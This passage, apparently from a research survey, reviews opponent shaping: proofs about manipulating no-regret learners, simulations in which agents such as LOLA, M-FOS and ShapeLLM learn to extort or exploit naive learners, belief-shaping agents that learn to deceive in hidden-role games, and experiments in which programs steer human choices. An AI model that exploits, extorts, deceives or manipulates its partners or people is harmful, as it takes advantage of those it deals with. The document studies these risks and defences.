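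This method has two serious drawbacks. The learners must know one another's payoffs, which rival sellers seldom do. They must also compute a Nash equilibrium, and computer scientists believe there is no efficient way to do this in general. Collina and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this second difficulty in all games. They construct a game in which the shaper's payoff equals whatever one of the learners could gain by changing its action. The shaper then profits in any round when the learners are away from equilibrium, so learners that deny it a profit must be playing close to equilibrium. A fast way to protect learners in every game could therefore be used to find equilibria quickly.

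### Auctions

The hardness result covers games in general, but protection is much easier in auctions because of their structure. *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions* (Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, 2024) showed that online gradient ascent, a simple rule that repeatedly adjusts a bidding strategy slightly in whichever direction would have raised profit, has low regret and resists manipulation by the seller.

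Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, found that a bidder's protection against manipulation depends on how it describes its own strategy and hardly at all on which learning rule it uses. Suppose a bidder offers 0 the 60% of the time when it values the item least, 1/2 the next 30%, and 1 the top 10%. Zhao describes this strategy by the shares 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After each round, the bidder works out how its expected profit would have changed if it had increased each share slightly, and it feeds those figures to a no-regret rule as though they were the payoffs of the three bids. Even multiplicative weights, which sellers can otherwise exploit badly, becomes safe when used this way.

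The benchmark is Myerson's optimal auction, which earns the seller the most revenue of any auction in which bidders do best by bidding their true values. Zhao proved that the seller's total revenue can exceed this benchmark only by an amount tied to the bidders' combined regret, so the excess per round shrinks to zero. With a single buyer, the benchmark is the revenue from the best fixed price, which was 300 over 1,200 rounds in the earlier example where the item's value varied. A seller facing a mean-based buyer in that example could approach 600.

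The guarantee holds for any number of bidders, even if the seller changes the auction's format every round, provided that raising a bid never makes it less likely to win and bidding zero costs nothing. It also requires every bidder to use the method, and Zhao notes that the result caps the seller's revenue but does not rule out every other kind of manipulation. *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) proves a similar result for first-price auctions and leaves open whether equally simple rules exist for other games.

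### Learners with budgets

A learner with a budget can't guarantee even low ordinary regret. Suppose, for example, that an advertiser has 250 to spend on 1,000 equally valuable ad slots, and the first 500 cost 1 each. The rest will either cost 1/2 each or be withdrawn from sale, and the advertiser doesn't know which. If they cost 1/2, the best single bid is 1/2, which wins all 500 of them. If they are withdrawn, the best single bid is 1, which wins 250 slots before the money runs out.

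An advertiser that has spent $s$ by the halfway point wins at least $s$ fewer slots than the best bid would have if the later slots are cheap, and $250 - s$ fewer if they are withdrawn. Whatever the value of $s$, one of these shortfalls is at least 125, and doubling both the campaign's length and its budget doubles that figure. Low swap regret is impossible too, since a learner's swap regret is never smaller than its ordinary regret.

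Fikioris and colleagues therefore set two less ambitious goals for budgeted learners. First, whenever the shaper sticks to one strategy for a while, the learner should do nearly as well as it would with the best reply its budget allows. Second, no shaper should be able to earn more than a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value.

That version differs from the original because a shaper with its own budget may have a legitimate reason to change its play. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives an example with two actions. If both players choose the first action, each earns 3 and the shaper pays 3 from its budget. If both choose the second, each earns 1 and the shaper pays nothing. Otherwise neither earns anything. The shaper can spend at most 1/2 per round on average.

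If the shaper mixes the two actions, the learner will choose the first only when the shaper plays it at least a quarter of the time. The shaper then spends at least 3/4 per round, which is over its budget, so its best fixed strategy is to play the second action throughout, which earns it 1 per round. But it can stay within its budget by playing the first action for one sixth of the game and the second for the rest, and both players then average 4/3 per round. The switch would work just as well if the learner adapted instantly, so it doesn't exploit slow learning. The budgeted Stackelberg value is therefore defined so that the shaper can split the game into two phases, with the learner replying optimally in each.

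The simple bid controller described earlier meets this standard in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. After each round, it updates its multiplier $\lambda$ by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\rho - p_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the learner's budget per round, $p_t$ is what the learner just paid and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Fikioris and colleagues proved that over $T$ rounds, a shaper can gain at most a constant times $T^{2/3}$ beyond the benchmark. For a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, or 1% of the rounds. The proof requires that the learner never places a positive but vanishingly small value on an item. Values in whole cents satisfy this condition, and without some such condition the shaper's extra gain can grow almost in proportion to $T$.

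The rule is completely predictable, which a shaper could exploit in other games. In matching pennies, a shaper who wins by mismatching can simulate a predictable learner and win every round instead of half. For general games with budgets, Fikioris and colleagues constructed a more complicated learner that makes randomised forecasts of what its actions will earn and cost, then chooses the best reply within its budget.

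They also found that protection from manipulation no longer guarantees good performance. A learner can be impossible to manipulate and still be too cautious, because its forecasting errors cancel out and it never discovers an action it could use some of the time. Their algorithm needs a separate correction for this.

### What protection costs

Being impossible to steer can be a disadvantage against some shapers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that no rule does at least as well as a low-swap-regret rule against every shaper and much better against some. But the same is true of many other rules, and some of those do better than low-swap-regret rules against particular shapers.

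A variation on the three-action game shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner earns an extra 1 in every round where the shaper plays Up or Down. The shaper can also walk away, which earns it 0.5 per round and leaves the learner with nothing. If the learner has low swap regret, the shaper can't average more than 0.5 in the long run, so it walks away and the learner earns 0. If the learner goes by running totals, the shaper stays because it can earn more by manipulating the learner. The shaper then averages 0.98 per round and the learner averages 1.

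Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest a compromise for a learner with a good guess about the other side's goals. The learner can start with the outcomes that a low-swap-regret rule permits and add others it expects to benefit from, while keeping its ordinary regret low in case the guess is wrong.

Learning rules can also take a very long time to protect the learner. In an example from Hartline, the shaper earns 1 when it plays Up and the learner plays Left. The learner earns a small amount $\varepsilon$ by playing Right against Up, and every other payoff is 0. The Stackelberg value is 0, because the learner's best reply to any strategy that includes Up is Right. But each round of Up and Left adds only $\varepsilon$ to the learner's regret, so the shaper's total gain can be as large as that regret divided by $\varepsilon$.

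If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the learner uses multiplicative weights tuned for payoffs as large as 1, Hartline's general bound on regret guarantees that the shaper's average gain is below 0.1 only after nearly three million rounds. The learner never loses more than 0.01 per round, so its principal might not notice or care, even though the shaper's gain is up to a hundred times the learner's loss.

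Even when the guarantee applies, the shaper can still earn its full Stackelberg value, which can leave the learner with very little. In the example where the item's value varied, fixed prices of 1/4 and 1 bring the seller the same revenue, but the buyer keeps 300 at the lower price and nothing at the higher one. Low swap regret doesn't give the buyer a way to make the seller choose the lower price.

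The same limitation affects cooperation. In the stag hunt, a shaper that always hunts the stag will lead a low-swap-regret learner to hunt it too, because that is the learner's best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to every fixed strategy, so the learner defects whatever the shaper does. This protects it from the lopsided cooperation that sharply lowered the payoffs of Garcia Segura and colleagues' naive learner, but also prevents the shaper from leading it into mutual cooperation.

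## Simulations in which agents are trained to shape other learners

In simulations, researchers decide only what to reward, and a program has to find its own shaping scheme by trial and error, whereas in the proofs a researcher works out the scheme in advance. Simulations are therefore better evidence of what a self-interested agent might learn to do unprompted, although most use small games and small networks.

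### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, known as LOLA (short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), assumes that the other agent is a naive learner. Such a learner changes its settings $\theta_2$ in whichever direction raises its own payoff fastest:

$$\Delta\theta_2 = \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. LOLA adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. As *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* sets out, the slope it climbs has two parts:

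$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1}}_{\text{direct term}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\partial \Delta\theta_2}{\partial \theta_1}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}}_{\text{shaping term}}$$

A naive learner follows only the direct term. The shaping term is the effect of agent 1's play on agent 2's next step, multiplied by the value of that step to agent 1.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose B cooperates with probability $p$ in every round, while A cooperates with probability $r$ if B has just cooperated and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used so far, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3, so over a long game

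$$V_A = 1 + 3p - rp, \qquad V_B = 1 + 3rp - p.$$

Reciprocating lowers A's immediate payoff, so a naive A lowers $r$. Once $r$ is below 1/3, B gains by lowering $p$, and the pair ends in mutual defection. If A uses LOLA, its update also accounts for B's next step, $\alpha(3r - 1)$, which grows as A reciprocates more. With $p = 0.5$, $r = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the direct term is −0.46 and the shaping term is 0.84. A therefore reciprocates more, and when $r$ passes 1/3, B starts to cooperate more too.

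A has no reason to be more generous than this requires. If B already always cooperates, A can keep it cooperating with $r$ just above 1/3, which earns A almost 3.67 and B barely more than 1. The harshest extortion strategies impose the same terms.

Two LOLA agents nevertheless tend to cooperate with each other. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, reports that the researchers were surprised when their agents settled on tit-for-tat. *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. LOLA models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the real opponent's current settings. If LOLA looks only a step or two ahead, the modelled learner still plays much like the real opponent, which is itself trying to extort and doesn't give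 in, and this pushes LOLA towards cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA look 20 steps ahead, the modelled learner drifted too far from the real opponent. Both agents then tried to extort each other and scored badly, though either could extort a fresh naive learner.

LOLA also needs to know the other agent's payoffs and learning rule, and it relies on second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from noisy play. Its aggressive play can also backfire. Lu and colleagues tested it on a version of Chicken in which a head-on crash gives each driver a payoff of −100. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each predicted that the other would learn to swerve and so kept driving straight.

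### Treating a whole game as one move

Lu and colleagues designed Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, to avoid these problems. It treats each full repeated game as a single move in a larger game, whose state includes the other agent's current policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Training then works as follows:

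1. Both agents start with random policies.
2. They play a full repeated game.
3. The other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule.
4. M-FOS reads both policies and picks its own policy for the next game.
5. After 100 such games, M-FOS adjusts the way it picks policies to raise its total payoff over all 100. The loop then starts again with a new random opponent.

M-FOS does not need a formula for how its opponent learns, because it observes the results of that learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, it sees the five probabilities that define the opponent's strategy, which a real counterparty would be unlikely to reveal, but in a more complicated coin-collecting game it learned from play alone. It also restarts its opponent's learning repeatedly, which nobody can do to a rival firm.

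Lu and colleagues used different prisoner's dilemma payoffs from those used here. Adding 3 to each of their payoffs doesn't change anyone's incentives, and gives each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore adds 2 to the other player's payoff instead of 3, so the scores below aren't directly comparable with those from other experiments. The scores are averages over all 100 games, with 3 added.

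| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 1.70 | 1.48 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The naive learner did better against LOLA than against another naive learner. M-FOS left both of its opponents with payoffs below 1, the amount either could have secured by always defecting, so it exploited them by the earlier test. Against the naive learner, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until its opponent became cooperative, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The naive learner kept adjusting, but its steps were too small to reach the best reply before M-FOS switched again.

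These results are a little weaker than they look in the table, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each opponent. Neither version pushed both opponents below 1. The version that beat the naive learner only drew with LOLA, at 1.97 to 1.98, and the version that beat LOLA left the naive learner with 1.31, more than it would get from mutual defection.

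To see what M-FOS would do against an opponent that didn't learn slowly, Lu and colleagues built one that sees M-FOS's next policy before each game and computes a near-perfect reply. M-FOS still averaged 2.29, and its policy closely matched the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had described ten years earlier, though it had not been given those strategies. Dharna and colleagues remark that if events had gone slightly differently, a machine might have been the first to discover extortion.

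### Extorters that learn to cooperate

Two M-FOS agents reach almost full cooperation only if each first trains against naive learners alone and then gradually meets the other M-FOS agent more often. Meulemans and colleagues explain that an agent training against naive learners discovers extortion, even if it starts out always defecting, because it can observe that its own behaviour changes theirs. When two such extorters meet, each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more, and further training turns both into cooperators. If the agents train only against each other from the start, they stay stuck in mutual defection because neither observes a learner responding to reciprocity.

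Meulemans and colleagues therefore trained agents in mixed groups that combined these two cases, without telling the agents whom they were facing. The agents cooperated with their own kind and extorted naive learners. An agent that cooperates perfectly with copies of itself in tests before release may therefore still take advantage of a simpler partner.

Meulemans and colleagues' training rule also corrected an error in M-FOS. Learning programs usually update on a batch of games at once. If a batch contains 100 games, a single move in one of them shifts the learner's update by only about a hundredth, but the updated learner then plays all 100 of the next games, so a shaper has to count that small effect 100 times. M-FOS's rule gives too much weight to the reward from the current game, so the small effects get lost. When the researchers used M-FOS's rule to train a modern sequence model, the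 agents defected from the first game and the whole mixed group ended up defecting. With the corrected rule, the shapers encouraged naive learners to cooperate in early games and exploited them in later ones.

They also tried a game in which two players pick apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can briefly freeze the other. The shaper got its naive partner to do more of the cleaning, but the partner still earned more than it did alongside agents trained by older methods. The experiment doesn't settle whether that counts as exploitation, because the answer depends on what else the partner could have done against this particular shaper.

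Weis and colleagues found that cooperation can arise without any special shaping algorithm. They had each agent play half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced and had to work it out as they played, and they ended up cooperating with each other. In a second run, the researchers identified the opponent at the start of each game, and the agents learned to defect. An agent that already knows its opponent has no need to adapt during the game, so its opponent can't shape it and the pressure towards cooperation disappears.

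The result is uncomfortable for designers because, as with low-swap-regret learners, making an agent harder to steer may remove what makes it cooperate.

### From small networks to a language model

M-FOS uses one network to play and another to choose policies. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) replaces both with a single network called Shaper. Its memory of the current game lets it reciprocate, and its memory of earlier games lets it track how its opponent is changing. In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma, again with 3 added to each payoff, Shaper averaged 2.9 and its naive opponent 0.2. In the same test, M-FOS averaged 2.4 and its opponent 0.7.

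Khan and colleagues also question an older benchmark, the coin-collecting game used by Lu and colleagues. A trained agent could do well in it by grabbing every coin before a beginner had learned to reach one. The beginner then learned nothing, so the result looked like successful shaping when the trained agent was only faster. Khan and colleagues recommend first checking that a beginner can learn against an ordinary, fully trained opponent.

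Garcia Segura and colleagues then adapted the approach to language models in an algorithm called ShapeLLM. Shaper stores its memory in a type of network that language models don't have, so ShapeLLM puts the memory in the prompt. Before each round, the shaper reads the last pair of moves and a running count of how often each outcome has occurred. The naive learner reads the rules and the last pair of moves. Both learn by updating their weights. The table gives average payoffs per round. The researchers ran each shaping experiment from five random starting points.

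| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Altered prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores in the prisoner's dilemma imply that the victim cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected in about 97% of them. The victim would have scored higher, earning 1, by always defecting. The shaper was therefore exploiting the way the victim learned, rather than winning a rational concession to extortion.

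The results in matching pennies lead to the same conclusion. One player wins 1 from the other if the two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing heads or tails at random, but the naive learner lost almost every round.

It is less clear whether the shaper exploited the naive learner in Chicken. When one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first earns 3 and the second earns 1, but if they crash, both lose 5. The naive learner ended up swerving and earning about 1 per round, which is the best reply to an opponent who always goes straight. Two naive learners reach the same lopsided outcome, but either one can come out ahead, whereas the shaper made sure that it always did. If the shaper would never have backed down, the learner could not have done better than swerve, so the result was a hard bargain rather than exploitation.

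Garcia Segura and colleagues checked that their results didn't depend on the victim being gullible. They changed the symbols for the moves so that the naive learner began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and it finished with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 respectively. Rewording the prompt didn't protect it either, and more suspicious victims only took longer to exploit.

However, the experimental setup probably inflated the shaper's results. The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings separately for most games and opponents, after finding that the default settings gave very different results from run to run, but they kept the victim's settings much closer to the defaults. A shaper facing a real counterparty would have fewer chances to find settings that work.

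The scores also come from 100 games that each pair played after training had ended, when the victim could no longer learn from its losses. To see why that matters, suppose that in the example with $p$ and $r$, A has brought B to full cooperation and then stops reciprocating, and B learns slowly, with $\alpha = 0.01$. Over the next ten games A averages 3.87 and B less than 0.05, much like the scores in the experiment. But B's $p$ falls by 0.01 after every game, and after 50 games A earns only 2.5 per game on average. To keep B cooperating in the long run, A would have to reciprocate a third of the time on average, which limits it to about 3.67. ShapeLLM's 3.96 may likewise be a temporary peak. Even a temporary advantage could still do harm if the shaper can leave at the right moment.

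The experiment does not establish how model size affects the outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be easier to exploit, or that larger ones may be better at shaping. They also note that real agents, unlike theirs, can talk, which would let them promise, threaten and explain.

### When both sides gain

In the stag hunt, the shaper was as selfish as before, yet it tripled its partner's payoff. A player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing, and because of that risk nine out of ten pairs of naive learners hunted hares instead. The shaper earned most when both players hunted the stag, so it benefited from teaching its partner to do so.

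In the prisoner's dilemma, getting the shaper to cooperate required changing its goals. Garcia Segura and colleagues doubled the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and kept everything else the same, including the algorithm and the model. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation instead of exploitation, and the naive learner's payoff rose from 0.10 to 2.86. A principal who cares only about money has no reason to make this change, because the shaper earned 3.96 by exploiting its partner and would have earned 3 from mutual cooperation under the original rewards.

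Generous goals can also leave a shaper open to exploitation. Garcia Segura and colleagues considered rewarding a shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs. Such a shaper gains 2 by cooperating, whatever its partner does, so the equilibrium is for the shaper to cooperate while its selfish partner defects. Doubling the reward for mutual cooperation avoids this, because the shaper benefits only if its partner also cooperates.

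Khan and colleagues found that shaping benefited both players in a more complicated version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players move around a grid, collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and then play a round in which their collections determine how likely they are to cooperate. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per game, whereas Shaper earned 22.44 and its naive partner 21.49. Early on, Shaper picked up most of the coins, especially the "defect" ones. Its partner was left with mainly "cooperate" coins, did well with them and kept choosing them. The shaping was selfish and somewhat coercive, but the partner earned nearly four times what it would have with another naive learner.

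The most ambitious attempt to use shaping for the common good concerns climate investment. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, used a successor to LOLA called Advantage Alignment, which doesn't need to differentiate through anyone's learning step. It works with *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turns out than the agent expected. At time $t$, agent $i$ replaces its own advantage $A^i_t$ with

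$$A^i_t + \beta\gamma \sum_{j \neq i} \Big( \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^i_k \Big) A^j_t,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping and $\gamma$ makes older events count for less. The inner sum is positive if things have recently gone better than expected for agent $i$. In that case, the formula rewards $i$ for actions that benefit the others. If things have gone badly, it rewards actions that hurt them. The result is a form of reciprocity that works in games with many players and many possible actions.

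Duque and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy in which five companies and three investors face a century of growing climate risk. Each company decides how much of its capital to spend on reducing the risk for everyone. The economy ended up richer with Advantage Alignment than with ordinary learners, even when investors in the ordinary learners' economy cared about almost nothing except companies' climate scores. The final level of risk was the same, but the companies spent less on reducing it because they spent at the right moments and shared the cost. Ordinary learners rewarded for everyone's total earnings stopped finding the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors.

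This is weak evidence about real markets. Spending on climate risk had so little effect in the original simulator that there was hardly a dilemma to solve, so Duque and colleagues made the spending 70 times as effective. All the companies also shared a single network, as did all the investors, and every agent used Advantage Alignment. The result shows that agents trained together in this way can solve a shared problem, but not that a single far-sighted company could shape competitors that learn by their own methods.

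### Shaping what others believe

The methods so far change how another agent will act in later games. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* works on what observers believe during the current one. It concerns games with hidden roles, such as Avalon, where two of the five players are secretly spies. An observer who sees an action $a$ updates the probability $b(z)$ that the player has role $z$ by Bayes' rule:

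$$b_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{\pi(a \mid z)\, b(z)}{\sum_{z'} \pi(a \mid z')\, b(z')},$$

where $\pi(a \mid z)$ is how likely a player in that role is to take the action. Suppose an observer thinks a player is equally likely to be a spy or not, and then sees a move that spies make 60% of the time and others 20% of the time. The probability that the player is a spy rises to 75%. The shaper works out how a change in its own play would alter several such updates in a row, and favours changes that lead to beliefs it has learned to associate with winning. Nobody tells it whether to deceive or to inform.

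When the shaper modelled each observer separately, it won about 56% of its games of Avalon, compared with 34% for an agent trained without shaping. A third agent, which received a bonus for every deceptive move, won only 24%. Deceiving everyone all the time was evidently a poor strategy, in part because a player also needs to signal to its allies. The results were much less certain in a game with richer graphics, where the best version won 20.5% of the time with a standard error of 13.8 points. When the shaper looked five updates ahead instead of three, it did worse than an agent trained without shaping, probably because errors in its model of the observers built up. The agents faced only opponents that had trained alongside them, so it's unclear whether they could mislead others.

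### Whether deployed agents learn enough to be shaped

All of these methods need a partner that keeps learning from the interaction. Khan and colleagues tested what happens when learning stops by freezing a naive learner after two games, without signalling the change to Shaper. Shaper responded by defecting. This let it keep exploiting a learner that had frozen while cooperative, and it was also the best reply to one that had frozen while defecting. A partner that has stopped learning can't be led into new mistakes or into cooperation, and it never recovers from the mistakes it has already learned.

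AI agents now in use might learn from their dealings in three ways: through retraining, through stored notes, or within the current conversation.

Garcia Segura and colleagues raise the possibility of retraining, in which a developer updates a model on records of its past interactions. Their own victim was an extreme case because it learned only from games against the shaper. A commercial model would learn from many users at once. If an update draws equally on a million conversations, a shaper that controls one of them contributes about a millionth of the change. It would also have to wait for the next version of the model to benefit. But a large marketplace, or a company that deals with the same model every day, could supply a substantial share of the data and would meet the updated model in all of its later transactions.

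Stored notes could make an agent easier to shape without any retraining. A purchasing agent that keeps a file on which suppliers have been cheap and reliable will change its behaviour from one order to the next. A supplier could offer bargains until its record in the file is good and then raise its prices, much as the seller did in the opening case. In ShapeLLM, though, only the shaper had such notes (its running counts), and the victim learned entirely through its weights. The experiment therefore shows that simple notes can help a shaper, but it did not test how easily they would mislead a victim.

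The third possibility has more direct support, because in Weis and colleagues' experiment an agent learned to extort a network with frozen weights. Frozen weights may even help the shaper. M-FOS had to restart its opponent's learning thousands of times, which is impossible with a live rival, but anyone with access to a released model can practise on it in as many new conversations as they like. Once a scheme works, it should work on every copy of the same version.

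It's harder to say how far this applies to commercial language models. Weis and colleagues' victim was a small network that had learned to find the best reply in one game. They expect models trained on diverse tasks to adapt in a similar way, but a model that adapts less to its own payoff would be harder to exploit. Many real negotiations are also too short for a shaper to instil a habit in its opponent and then profit from it.

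Programs that set bids or prices are the most likely targets at present, because their sole purpose is to adjust to past results, and they may do so thousands of times a day. Language-model agents come closer to meeting the conditions when they deal repeatedly with the same partner and keep records of those interactions. An agent that makes a single purchase and remembers nothing gives a shaper almost no learning to influence. It can still lose money in simpler ways, as GPT-OSS-120B did when it kept cooperating with Piche and colleagues' greedy agents.

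## Experiments in which programs steer human choices

Simulated learners optimize only their own payoff, but people often care about fairness too, and some will give up money to limit the gains of a partner who takes too much. This could protect them from a shaper, and researchers first tested this possibility with the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had described.

### People against extortionate programs

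In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students play 60 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a program. The students knew they would play many rounds with the same opponent, but not that it was a computer. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, each player earned €0.30 if both cooperated and €0.10 if both defected; if only one defected, that player earned €0.50 and the other nothing.

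Sixteen students faced a strongly extortionate program, which gained three times as much over mutual defection as its partner did. Another 16 faced a strongly generous program, which lost three times as much as its partner when play fell short of full cooperation. The other 28 faced milder versions of the two. A student would earn the most against any of the programs by cooperating in every round. The table shows average earnings per round in euro cents for the two strong programs.

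| | Program | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, if the student always cooperated | 37 | 19 |
| Extortion, actual result | 19 | 13 |
| Generosity, if the student always cooperated | 30 | 30 |
| Generosity, actual result | 24 | 28 |

The extortionate programs outscored their partners, as the theory guarantees, but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against the two extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the two generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the extorted students didn't cooperate at all, and fewer than 14% cooperated every time. Against the stronger extortionate program, a student who cut cooperation by ten percentage points lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

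Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. But a habit of reciprocating could produce a similar pattern. Students cooperated 81% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise, and the extortionate programs defected often. Inexperience could also explain it, since 60 rounds may be too few to work out how a partly random opponent behaves. However, the generous programs were just as complicated, and students learned to cooperate with them.

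Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether the length of the game and the students' beliefs about their opponent had affected the result. They ran the two strong programs again with 256 students, in eight groups of 32. Half the groups played about 60 rounds and the other half about 500. Within each half, some groups knew they were playing against a computer program and the others didn't.

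Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game was long and the students knew about the program. In that case, with 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 5 for a lone defector, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous one 2.26. The relationships that the programs enforce imply that their partners averaged about 1.65 and 2.75, respectively. Cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, but it fell over time when students in the long game didn't know about the program. In the short game, extortion earned less than generosity when students didn't know about the program and about the same when they did.

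Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to demand fairness from a machine. The students may also have concluded that a machine wouldn't relent, in which case giving in was sensible, because this program never changed course. But giving in harms people who deal with such programs later. A firm choosing between the two programs does better with the generous one if people punish extortion, but with the extortionate one if they give in to machines. Telling customers that they are dealing with software could therefore make extortion more profitable, at least in long relationships that customers can't leave.

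Experiments between people show other limits to punishment as a defence. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 players who had the power to replace a partner became extorters. They averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, compared with 22.1 for both sides when the player with this power didn't extort. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners punished extorters by defecting, but extorters who could win a €10 bonus for coming out ahead didn't become more cooperative. Punishment discourages extorters only if they lose more income than they gain in other ways.

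Punishing extortion also cost little in these games. The average student in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment gave up about €4 over an hour by holding out against the strong extorter. Someone who stood to lose a month's rent might give in sooner.

### Steering people who reply optimally

Press and Dyson's strategies come from a formula. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) instead built a machine that found its strategy by trial and error while playing against a person. Their experiment is one of the closest tests of opponent shaping on humans, though it had only 20 participants.

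Each participant used a mouse or touchscreen to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on the participant's position $h$ and on a hidden number $m$ chosen by the machine. The machine had a cost of its own to keep low:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(m-h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h^2.$$

This cost is lowest when $h$ and $m$ are both 0, which wasn't the participant's best outcome. The machine controlled only $m$, so it had to get the participant to move $h$.

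It did this by adjusting how strongly $m$ followed $h$, without any information about what the participants were trying to achieve. In each pair of trials, the machine tried two slightly different strengths and shifted towards the one that gave it the lower cost. Each change altered which position made the bar shortest, and the participant moved accordingly. By the end, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from its minimum, which left the participants worse off.

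The participants made no obvious mistake, because their positions stayed close to the best reply to the machine's actions. By the earlier test, this was hard bargaining rather than exploitation, unless the machine would have given way to someone who refused to follow. The participants also had little reason to suspect an unfair partner, since they saw only the bar.

In a separate experiment with another 20 people, the machine was the naive learner, and the faster it adapted, the more the outcome favoured the person. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) describes a learning rule with which a machine steers play in a similar game to the outcome best for the person.

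### Adversaries trained on human choices

Training a program directly against people would take far too many trials for most tasks. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, therefore trained theirs against an imitation of people, in two stages:

1. They collected records of people doing an ordinary version of a task and fitted a neural network to them. From a person's past actions and rewards, the network learned to predict that person's next choice.
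2. They froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. The adversary controlled what the network saw or earned, and it received a reward whenever the network behaved as the researchers wanted.

They then tested the adversary on new people recruited through the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. In two of the three tasks, the first network tracked each person's choices and passed a running summary to the adversary, which used it to select its next action.

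In one of these tasks, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever their choice paid out. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall, but people still chose the adversary's target 70% of the time. The adversary had learned to place rewards on the target when people were likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one. This is shaping in the full sense, because the adversary influenced people's choices through what they learned from their rewards.

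The adversary depended heavily on an accurate model of its victim. When Dezfouli and colleagues used it against a simple Q-learner, it drew only 55% of choices to the target. An adversary trained on Q-learners did little better against the simulated humans, at 58%. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which introduced the task, found the same problem in simulation. A reward schedule drew 64% of choices when it was designed with the correct model of the chooser and 53% when it was designed with the wrong one.

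A later competition using the same task suggests that companies with a lot of behavioural data are not the only ones who can steer people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, won it with an algorithm they designed by hand from a single psychological idea, that people like regularity. The target option rewarded every second choice at first, then every third, and so on, as long as the person kept choosing it. Trying the other option broke the pattern. The 262 people who faced the algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly the trained adversary's rate.

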